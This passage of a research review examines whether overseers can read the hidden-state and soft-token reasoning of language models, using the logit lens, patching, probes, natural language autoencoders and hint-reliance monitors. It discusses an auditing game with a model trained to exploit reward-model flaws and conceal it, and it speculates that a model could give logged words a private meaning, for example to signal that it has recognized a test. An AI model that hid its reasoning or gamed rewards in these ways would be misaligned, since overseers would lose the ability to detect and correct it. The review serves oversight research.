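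They also used a version of Coconut to train a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning, the same small model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model 83%, where guessing would score 50%. The Coconut model's vectors were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes in the puzzle's graph than to those of other nodes. At the first step, links from reachable nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, links from reachable nodes averaged 0.29 and other links 0.12, while links on the correct route averaged 2.23. So the model explored widely at first and then concentrated on the route to the answer.

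*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* uses probability theory to derive a stricter test that a soft token should pass if it preserves uncertainty. The model's prediction from a blend should equal the weighted average of its predictions from each word alone. Suppose "tax" has a 90% chance of coming next after "add" and a 10% chance after "subtract". After a blend of 60% "add" and 40% "subtract", "tax" should have a 58% chance. A model that follows only the top word would give it 90%. The result of Backour's color experiment was close to following only the top word.

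### Which word the model follows

Wu and colleagues tested the same thing during real reasoning, using QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At each step, they ran the model with the full soft token, with only its top word, and with only its second word. They compared the predictions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical and largest when they have nothing in common. The soft token's prediction was nearly always very close to the top word's, while its divergence from the second word's prediction was often close to the maximum.

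One reason could be that the top word usually has most of the weight, so they also looked at steps where the two leading words would take the reasoning in different directions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They examined these blends with the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from any layer through the output layer to see which tokens it favors. In the first two or three layers, the blend's favored tokens increasingly overlapped with those of both words. In later layers, the overlap with the top word rose to 100%, while the overlap with the second word declined. The model apparently starts to process both words but then drops the one with less weight.

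This is good evidence that an overseer can usually rely on the top word. At some steps, though, the full soft token led to a different prediction than the top word alone would have. As these differences added up, the sequence of top words moved away from what the model would have written under greedy decoding.

Results from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also suggest that the model can work without a clear top word. When QwQ-32B read equal parts of its three leading words at every step, it still solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 96.8% for weighted blends and 97.1% for text, but it used about 25% more tokens than with text. Perhaps the model uses the surrounding text to identify the word that fits. If so, a record of the weights wouldn't show which word it had followed.

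### Three tests of superposition

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three settings. Only one of them uses soft tokens.

| Setting | Models | What the model reads back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | QwQ-32B and two others | Soft tokens | The model treats a blend almost like its top word |
| Fine-tuning with Coconut | Pretrained GPT-2 | Hidden states | The model finds the answer without step-by-step reasoning |
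| Coconut from scratch | Small models like GPT-2 | Hidden states | The smallest models keep several candidates |

The first test of soft tokens compared whole runs of Soft Thinking with runs of ordinary text. Every 50 steps, it used the logit lens at five layers to measure how uncertain the model was about the next word. If the model were following several lines of reasoning with soft tokens, it should have been more uncertain than with ordinary text. Average uncertainty was nearly identical at every layer.

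Those runs could have contained different reasoning, so the researchers also replaced one soft token at a time with its top word. The activations were nearly identical, as described earlier. The researchers also measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was at most about 0.1 and fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers.

At the steps where the weights were most evenly spread, the model was mostly undecided between punctuation marks or prepositions, such as "(" or "{". For an overseer, an even spread in the log is therefore a poor sign of hesitation over anything important. It might be more useful to search for steps where the words with the most weight have different meanings.

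In the second setting, they trained GPT-2 on ProsQA using the original Coconut method. The model scored 99.0% with six hidden states and 96.6% with none. They used the output layer to read the model's hidden states, much as Hao and colleagues had done, and grouped the results into the correct next step, wrong neighbors, the final answer and everything else. The final answer ranked first from the beginning, whereas in a model trained on written reasoning, the correct next step ranked first until the end.

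The vectors may still matter on a few puzzles, since the model solved 17 of 500 only when it had them, and on those it hadn't settled on the answer at the start. But the overall result agrees with the earlier evidence from pause tokens that Coconut's success on ProsQA doesn't depend on a search through hidden states.

In the third setting, the researchers trained models of different depths from scratch on a simpler version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens:

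| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden states | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without hidden states | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

In the two-layer model, the correct next step was the leading candidate at intermediate steps, but the alternatives kept substantial probability. This supports Zhu and colleagues' theory for a model of the size they studied. But the model probably depends on its hidden states less than the drop to 13.8% suggests. If these puzzles offer two choices, as Zhu and colleagues' did, guessing would score 50%. A score so far below that suggests the model couldn't produce a sensible answer in a format it had never been trained on.

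Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give two reasons why superposition disappears in larger models: pretraining teaches a model to commit to one word in its last layers, and a model with more capacity can find shortcuts. Their evidence doesn't separate these well, because the pretrained GPT-2 has 12 layers, which is large by the standards of the experiment. A two-layer model first trained on written solutions still kept several candidates, so learning to predict words isn't enough to remove superposition. The 12-layer model scored only 61.6%, so it may have failed to learn the task rather than found a shortcut.

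*The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, another version of the paper, includes only the first two settings and concludes that current methods don't use superposition. The small models trained from scratch show that this conclusion is too broad for hidden states, but it agrees with Wu and colleagues' tests of soft tokens in models that haven't been trained on them.

### Soft tokens after heavy training

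Both sets of experiments on soft tokens used models trained only on ordinary text, so their results may not hold for models trained extensively on soft tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that soft tokens trained by reinforcement learning still need to be tested. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone would teach a model to follow several lines of reasoning, because existing models show so little of this ability to build on, but they left such training for future work.

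Neither study addresses the possibility that the words in the log stay the same while their meanings change. Training rewards correct answers, not ordinary usage, so a model might learn to use a 10% share of "wait" to mean that it has recognized a test. An overseer would see a familiar word in the log and have no obvious reason to doubt its usual meaning.

The closest published evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who printed some of the reasoning from a model trained with SofT-GRPO. They report that the most probable words remained readable, and they interpret the new blends of "Yeah" and "No" as a sign that the model was keeping both branches open. That may be right, but the blends could also have acquired a meaning of their own, and a few printed examples aren't enough to tell which.

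A better test could use the penalty in SofT-GRPO's training loss for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is measured by giving both models the same history of soft tokens and comparing their predictions for the next step. If a blend had acquired a private meaning, the trained model should respond to it differently from the original, and the divergence would rise at that step. Zheng and colleagues used this measure to explain why training collapsed under looser settings, not to check meaning. An overseer could log it for each step alongside the weights. The average alone wouldn't be enough, because a code that appeared in only a few steps would barely change it. A high value also wouldn't prove that a code exists, since a model that has improved at mathematics should sometimes predict differently from the original.

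Trained vectors can move far from ordinary language. In a related experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained ten vectors to make a small language model add or multiply a list of numbers without written instructions. When the researchers asked the model what the vectors meant without showing it any numbers, it produced incoherent text, including fragments of Hebrew and Greek. The model could often learn to describe the task correctly when they kept the context from training.

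Those vectors were free to take any value, and gradients shaped them directly. Truncated blends trained by reinforcement learning have much less freedom, so the same failure is less likely. But the experiment is a reason to test a trained soft token in the context where the model used it, because a meaningful vector could look like noise in isolation.

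## Reading hidden states, and testing whether the reading is right

A soft-token log shows an overseer which words went into the model's next input, so the overseer only has to find out which ones the model followed. A hidden state has no labels, so the overseer has to assume a translation into words or train one, then check whether the vector contains what the translation shows and whether the model uses it.

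### The logit lens

The simplest translation method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training or labeled examples. But it is reliable only if the model stores intermediate results in the same form as words it is about to write, and nothing in Coconut's or CODI's training requires the model to do so.

In the four-word square, the hidden state (3, −2) gives "stop" 98% of the probability, and so does (2, −3). The two vectors are 23 degrees apart and are different inputs to the next step, but a person reading only the top word would see no difference. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so they can differ in many more ways without changing the top words.

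In a favorable case, the lens can reveal the intermediate results of a model's arithmetic. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with CODI's usual six latent steps, then gave it 1,000 short problems made by filling 20 templates with different numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each current member recruits 2 more. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, and the same two positions held the intermediate results across the templates. Most other readings were low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning.

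The correct intermediate values also appeared with high probability on problems the model got wrong, so finding a value with the lens doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Activation patching

Patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. They don't have to translate the activation into words, but they do need to be able to set up two runs that differ in a known way.

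In the CODI experiment, the researchers overwrote one latent vector at a time with an average of vectors from other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate value, accuracy stayed the same. If they had a different value, accuracy fell, but only at the third and fifth vectors. The researchers then tried to change the answer predictably. For example, replacing 16 with 20 in the fifth vector for the team problem should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often, perhaps because the question still implied 24.

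To remove that influence, they averaged the activations over many versions of each question, which hid the specific numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the latent vectors back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact problems. Vectors from other problems with the same two intermediate values worked just as well, so the useful content of the vectors was mostly those two values.

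This is good causal evidence, but it comes from an easy case. Every problem had exactly two intermediate results, so the researchers knew what to look for and could learn where to find it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property. The usual kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. With weights of 1 and −1, the state (3, −2) would score 5, and an overseer could flag any score above a chosen threshold. An overseer can use a probe to look for something no single word expresses, such as whether the model has recognized a file as a trap. But someone has to choose the property in advance and collect labeled examples of it.

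Chang and colleagues used a similar method to compare latent vectors with written reasoning. They trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the hidden states at the end of each written step. The mapping raised the vectors' cosine similarity to those hidden states by 0.61, and the researchers conclude that the latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the steps.

That conclusion is too strong. A map could increase similarity a lot just by learning the typical direction of a written step's activations. Both sets of vectors also come from the same question, so the map could succeed by using information about the question that the model never used in its reasoning.

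### Descriptions in ordinary language

Verbalizers are language models trained to describe an activation in sentences. Some, called activation oracles, answer specific questions about the activation. Researchers can train these only on cases where they already know the answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts that both begin as copies of the model under study:

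1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It runs the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, then applies a learned linear adjustment.

The adjustment is necessary because the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a prompt that contains a description, not the text the original model was reading (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

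Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as an input embedding. The team fixed this by training both parts beforehand on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation.

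They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstruction scores 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. Training on summaries produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

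### The audit result

The team tested the system in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. The target had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study. One resulting habit was adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won if it identified the motive behind the habits.

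Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

Two details of the setup probably helped. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. The team had also added a clause to the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier version undervalued it.

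The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up, included individual habits but not the motive behind them. This could be a problem for hidden-state feedback, which returns a vector from the last layer. An overseer might also have to read earlier layers to find out why the model produced that vector.

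### When a description is wrong

The descriptions often include false details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that broad claims about a text's topic were right about 64% of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more credence to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, which were more often true. An overseer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

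For those claims, the team changed a description and checked whether the model's behavior changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the verbalizer's description indicated that it planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Like patching, this test supports a particular reading by showing that the model's output depends on what the reading describes.

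Good reconstruction is weaker support because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, it shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation. In a synthetic test where the researchers knew the truth, jointly trained verbalizers and reconstructors regularly developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which a similar system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

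Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so their system probably doesn't hide information in its exact choice of words. But a false statement is still false after translation, so these tests couldn't rule out the kind of code found in the synthetic test.

More training may not help either. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but also added more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to distinguish between ranges of possible activations rather than only match one. This kept the descriptions useful and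 slowed the growth in unsupported details.

The Anthropic team developed and tested its autoencoders on models that reason in text. Researchers have mostly returned to the logit lens and small models to study how readable hidden-state reasoning is.

### Whether the latent steps are needed

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the vectors contained any reasoning to read. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut and CODI, then stopped the latent phase early. On the ProntoQA and ProsQA logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all of them. Across the tests, models trained on written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answers settled.

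On GSM8K arithmetic, the latent models did need some of their steps. But they had also trained on worked solutions, which models trained only to answer directly never see. To separate the effect of that training from the effect of the latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer in three ways: directly, after latent steps, or after written reasoning. All three modes learned from the same worked solutions. These are the differences in GSM8K accuracy:

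| Model | Latent steps compared with direct answers | Written reasoning compared with latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | −0.3 points | +19.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | +0.9 points | +29.3 points |
| GPT-2, CODI | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | −2.4 points | +19.9 points |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe use this comparison mainly to explain the results on logic puzzles, but it also weakens the case for latent steps in arithmetic, because only one of the four models clearly benefited. The same three-way training for CODI on Llama showed a benefit of 4.9 points in the paper with the earlier patching experiment, so the result for that pairing is unsettled.

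Both figures are far smaller than the 21 points an ordinary CODI model built on Llama lost when *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* removed the model's vectors. That drop shows that the model had come to depend on its vectors, but not that they made it much better at arithmetic.

### Recovering a solution from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe next searched the arithmetic models' latent steps for correct solutions, using the ten highest-scoring tokens from the logit lens at each step. They worked backward from the final answer through a known solution, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier.

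One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the top tokens at three latent positions were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum. The numbers 5 and 8 appeared as lower-ranked tokens at a position before the one where 40 ranked first. At other positions, the top token was the marker that precedes an answer.

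The researchers accepted any of several valid solutions. These are the shares of correctly answered problems where they found one:

| Where the inputs to each step could come from | GPT-2 with Coconut | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors only | 65% | 8–17% |
| Latent vectors or the question | 93% | 65–71% |

The large gap between the rows for the other three models means their vectors mostly contained results rather than the numbers that produced them. The search also ignored operators such as plus and times, because the vectors rarely showed them. A solution is therefore only a compatible set of numbers, not a full record of the reasoning.

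Solutions taken from other problems matched only 2 to 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem. This rules out the possibility that ten tokens per step could match almost anything. But numbers from an unrelated problem are unlikely to fit, so a wrong solution using the same question's numbers would have been a harder test. The researchers also found correct solutions in 24 to 36% of the problems the models got wrong, where an incorrect line of reasoning was apparently stronger.

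An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to look for. For this case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the top number at each latent step and list the calculations that could have produced it. If a vector shows 40, one candidate is 5 × 8. To test this, they change the number of sudokus in the question from 8 to 9 and check whether the same position now shows 45. They run three such tests for each step and join the steps that pass into a complete solution.

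With GPT-2 and Coconut, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. Recovery was up to 62 points lower when the model's answer was wrong. Coconut did up to 49 points worse on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's results differed by no more than 8 points between the two models.

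The method recovers solutions less often when the answer is wrong, so a failure to find one might be a sign that an answer is unreliable. But this means the method fails most often when an overseer has the most reason to look. It also needs a question with numbers to change and a calculation that predicts the new result, and it isn't clear what the equivalents would be for a plan to hide something. The tests covered 460 problems, chosen because every number was distinct and fit in one token.

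Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational, and say the vectors could be readable because the model was trained on worked solutions. The number in the vector changes when the question does, but this doesn't show that the model uses that number to reach its answer.

### The same patterns without feedback

A more basic problem is that a readable pattern might appear even if no information passed from one latent step to the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests this by comparing Coconut and CODI with matched controls. One control follows Coconut's staged training but receives learned pause tokens as input instead of its own hidden states. Another keeps the hidden-state feedback but trains on examples from a different stage 30% of the time.

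On ProsQA, the model with pause tokens also showed the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search, in which probability gradually concentrates on categories that lead to the answer. In GPT-2, the model with mixed stages reversed the pattern even though it still had the feedback. The order of training therefore seems to affect this pattern more than the feedback does.

On arithmetic, researchers using the logit lens found correct intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI. Even a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning showed an alternating pattern like CODI's when they inserted latent positions. In every model, the match between each vector and the corresponding written step got much worse after the first few steps.

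When the researchers repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's alternating pattern disappeared. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the same base model stored results at the third and fifth vectors. The earlier experiment's fixed templates may explain the difference. If every problem has two intermediate results, the model can store them in the same places each time, but GSM8K problems take one to eight steps.

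The controls don't show that the readings are false. A pause-token model can calculate 30 from the question and store it at a latent position, and an overseer who finds it there has read it correctly. But the overseer can't conclude from this that the next step used the 30, or that the vectors together form a chain of reasoning.

### What the interventions show

The researchers then used three kinds of intervention to find out what the vectors did. In the first, they removed all latent steps. On ProsQA, this lowered accuracy noticeably only for GPT-2 with mixed stages, by about 4 points. These are the GSM8K results:

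| Training method | GPT-2, with steps → without | Llama-3.2-1B, with steps → without |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

The mixed-stage GPT-2 model improved without its latent steps. Its training included examples with a full written solution and no vectors, so it probably went back to writing the solution out. Models trained only on written reasoning got 41.9% and 53.3%, which fits this explanation. If that's right, an overseer could turn off the latent steps in a model trained on mixed stages and get readable reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy.

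The second intervention was a form of patching. The researchers ran the model on a different question, inserted activations from the original run and measured how far its predictions returned to the original:

Recovery = 1 − (divergence after patching) / (divergence before patching)

If the other question caused a divergence of 2.0 and patching reduced it to 0.5, recovery would be 0.75. On ProsQA, patching the latent vectors recovered nothing, while patching activations from the question recovered a great deal. On arithmetic with GPT-2, patching all the latent positions together gave the best recovery for both Coconut and CODI. In Llama, CODI's vectors still had a strong effect, but Coconut's had almost none.

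For the third, the researchers looked for the directions within each vector that most affected the model's loss. On arithmetic, removing these directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing them had no effect, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did.

The researchers conclude that a model's use of its latent vectors is a matter of degree. The arithmetic results support this well. The ProsQA results are less convincing, because the researchers amplified the directions by up to 100 times, which produces inputs the model would never generate itself. They also acknowledge that finding an influential direction doesn't reveal what that direction means.

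Chang and colleagues interpret their own interventions more favorably, as evidence that latent vectors hold steerable plans:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector toward the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector along the answer's gradient | 24.1% |
| Insert all the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
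| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The middle two rows show that small, well-chosen edits can change an answer. The other rows suggest that the vectors usually had little effect on it. Removing all the latent vectors left nearly nine in ten answers unchanged, and substituting another problem's vectors changed only one in 40. Keeping the first vector saved only 2 points, which gives little support to the idea that early vectors are especially important. The larger models that Chang and colleagues used may depend less on latent steps for simple arithmetic.

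Chang and colleagues also used such edits to improve accuracy on mathematics tests by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This is modest evidence that the vectors are useful places to intervene. Their main experiments had no pause-token control, so they don't show whether the effects depend on feeding hidden states back.

### Could one vector be easier to read than many words?

Some people argue that hidden-state reasoning could eventually be easier to oversee than text. They expect written reasoning to become harder to read as training intensifies. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training on the answer can also change how the model writes its reasoning. Hidden states look less like an answer, so this training might affect them less. If each vector replaces a whole written step, an interpreter could also translate one vector at a time instead of piecing together a thought spread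 over many strange words.

The CODI patching experiment gives this idea some support, because individual vectors held intermediate results in a form that worked across problems. SIM-CoT's decoder, which learns to write out one reasoning step from one vector, is close to the kind of translator the argument depends on.

But the vectors in these experiments rarely held a whole thought. In most of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, they contained a result without its inputs, and operators were usually missing. An interpreter would have to find the rest in the question or in other vectors, which is the kind of reassembly that was supposed to be unnecessary under this argument. Later steps can also attend to what every layer stored at an earlier position, so even a perfect translation of the returned vector could miss information the model uses.

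The evidence also comes from models that learned to reproduce short written solutions, while the argument is about much more capable models, whose vectors might have no written counterpart. A vector that combined many ideas could be harder to translate than one that held a single number. None of these experiments tests the more plausible part of the argument, that training on answers distorts hidden states less than it distorts text.

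Tools for reading activations also work on models that reason in text. An overseer of such a model can read its transcript, apply a verbalizer or a probe to its hidden states, and compare the results. If the model reasons only in hidden states, the overseer has no transcript of the reasoning and must rely on the tools' output alone. Oversight would improve only if that output were more reliable than a transcript and activation readings combined, and current tools are far from that.

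## A monitoring experiment on written and hidden-state reasoning

Translating a hidden state helps an overseer only if it makes some behavior easier to catch. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, gave the same questions to models that reason in writing and models that reason in hidden states. They measured how well several monitors could detect one behavior, a model's reliance on a hint from the user.

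### The hint

The researchers ran each question twice, once as written and once with an added hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think." They counted a model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to infer whether the model would have answered differently without it.

The hinted answer in these tests was always correct. A wrong hint would have made the monitor's job too easy. On the math problems, CODI and SIM-CoT gave a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 1% of the time, so a monitor could flag every answer that matched a wrong hint and nearly always be right. A match with a correct hint could mean either that the model copied the answer or that it solved the problem.

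Because of this choice, models could rely on the hint only for questions they got wrong without it. A monitor could therefore score well by identifying which questions a model finds hard, without detecting any copying.

### Training the models to use it

The experiment used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT. The math problems came from GSM8K, and the written solutions were bare equations, about three per problem. The other task was ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with about two sentences of reasoning each. Each cell shows accuracy without the hint and then with it:

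| Model | Math | Math after hint training | Commonsense | Commonsense after hint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.5% → 47.5% | 25.3% → 99.6% | 68.3% → 75.0% | 68.3% → 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% → 58.7% | 59.5% → 98.6% | 62.9% → 86.4% | 63.2% → 95.5% |
| CODI | 55.5% → 30.7% | 54.4% → 94.5% | 66.4% → 67.4% | 65.8% → 96.3% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% → 29.5% | 54.5% → 93.4% | 64.4% → 66.4% | 63.4% → 98.8% |

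Before hint training, telling CODI and SIM-CoT the right answer nearly halved their math accuracy, perhaps because they treated the hinted number as another quantity in the problem. The researchers needed models that relied on hints, so they trained all four versions further on a mix of questions with and without them. In math, 80% of these examples included a correct hint. The researchers saved copies of each model as its reliance grew and tested the monitors on every copy.

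### The monitors and their scores

The simplest monitor, exact match, flags any answer that equals the hint. The second is Qwen3-14B, a larger language model with no special training for the task. It reads the question, the hint and the written reasoning, then judges whether the hint steered the answer. The third, a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, reads the question and the visible output. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the researchers also trained versions that read the top ten logit-lens tokens for each vector. They trained another version for SIM-CoT that reads the decoder's text. The last monitor is a probe on the monitored model's activations at the answer.

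The researchers compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a monitor gives a random response that relied on the hint a higher score than a random one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose two responses that relied on the hint score 0.9 and 0.4, and two that didn't score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs with one response from each group, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

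Ferreira and colleagues report average scores on new datasets and the change from the original ones. Subtracting the change gives these averages for GSM8K, to within about 0.01:

| Monitor on math | Direct answer | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Untrained reader | Not tested | 0.88 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned, visible text | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
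| Fine-tuned, with logit lens | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, with decoder text | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

### Contradictions in the written math

Written reasoning helped with monitoring in math because models that copied the hint usually gave an answer that contradicted their own equations. In one case, the model wrote 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60. The answer disagreed with the last equation in 79% of responses that relied on the hint and 4% of those that didn't.

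Given those two rates, a rule that flagged every such disagreement would have an AUROC of about (0.79 + 0.96)/2 = 0.88, the same as the untrained reader. So the disagreement was probably most of the useful information that a monitor got from the written reasoning in this task. The rule would still be hard to use if reliance were rare. If one response in 1,000 involved reliance, the rule would raise about 40 false alarms for each real case.

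The contradictions may also come from the hint training. Since every hint in the math training was correct, the model could learn to copy the hinted number even when its equations led to a different one. A model under pressure to look consistent might instead write equations that lead to the hint.

Larger reasoning models often mention the hint. In tests of open-weight models with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases the hint influenced. The small Llama model had learned to write only equations for math, so it had no natural way to show that its answer came from the user. Text could do better in a comparison that used fuller written reasoning.

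### What the logit lens recovered

In math, adding logit-lens tokens raised the fine-tuned monitor's score on CODI and SIM-CoT from 0.81 to 0.89, most of the way to the 0.92 for written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder raised the score only to 0.83, even though it had learned to translate vectors into written steps.

The decoder's output was well formed but often repetitive or wrong. One problem asks how many gallons of tea there were at a party if 10 quarts remained after 4 students drank 1.5 quarts each and 16 drank 2 each. The solution is 6 + 32 + 10 = 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. The decoder wrote two correct steps, "16\*2=32" and "6+32=38", followed by "10+8=18", "10+12=22" (twice) and "12+8=20". The model answered 12, as the hint suggested. The 12s in the decoded steps might come from the hint, but a person reading the steps couldn't be sure.

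The logit-lens tokens weren't much easier for a person to read, since symbols such as "=" and "\*" were among the most common. The monitor may have done better with them because it received ten candidates per vector and had learned from labeled examples which patterns accompanied copying. The result is useful for automated monitoring, but it doesn't show that a person could follow the reasoning.

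### Commonsense questions

Reading the reasoning helped much less on ECQA. These averages come from the same subtraction:

| Monitor on commonsense questions | Direct answer | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Untrained reader | Not tested | 0.67 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned, visible text | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
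| Fine-tuned, with logit lens | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned, with decoder text | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

A commonsense answer can have many plausible justifications, so a model that follows the hint can often write a reason for its answer. The researchers counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. In one example, the model explained that people use a comforter in the bedroom and then chose "living room". Mismatches appeared in 26% of responses that relied on the hint and 7% of those that didn't. A rule based on these mismatches alone would score about 0.60.

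To test whether the shortage of mismatches explained the weak result, the researchers replaced the reasoning in every response that relied on the hint with reasoning from a random question. The fine-tuned monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so it can evidently use a mismatch when there is one. But reasoning about a different question is a much more obvious mismatch than a model would normally produce, so the test doesn't show how many realistic cases the monitor could catch.

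The hidden-state translations added almost nothing here. For questions about the US gold reserve, fish markets and mountain snakes, SIM-CoT's decoder repeatedly produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house." CODI's most common logit-lens tokens included "typically" and "especially".

### Results on new datasets

The researchers then used the same monitors on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Scores for the answer probe held up in math but not for hidden-state models on the social questions:

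| Model | Probe on SVAMP | Change from GSM8K | Probe on SIQA | Change from ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| CODI | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

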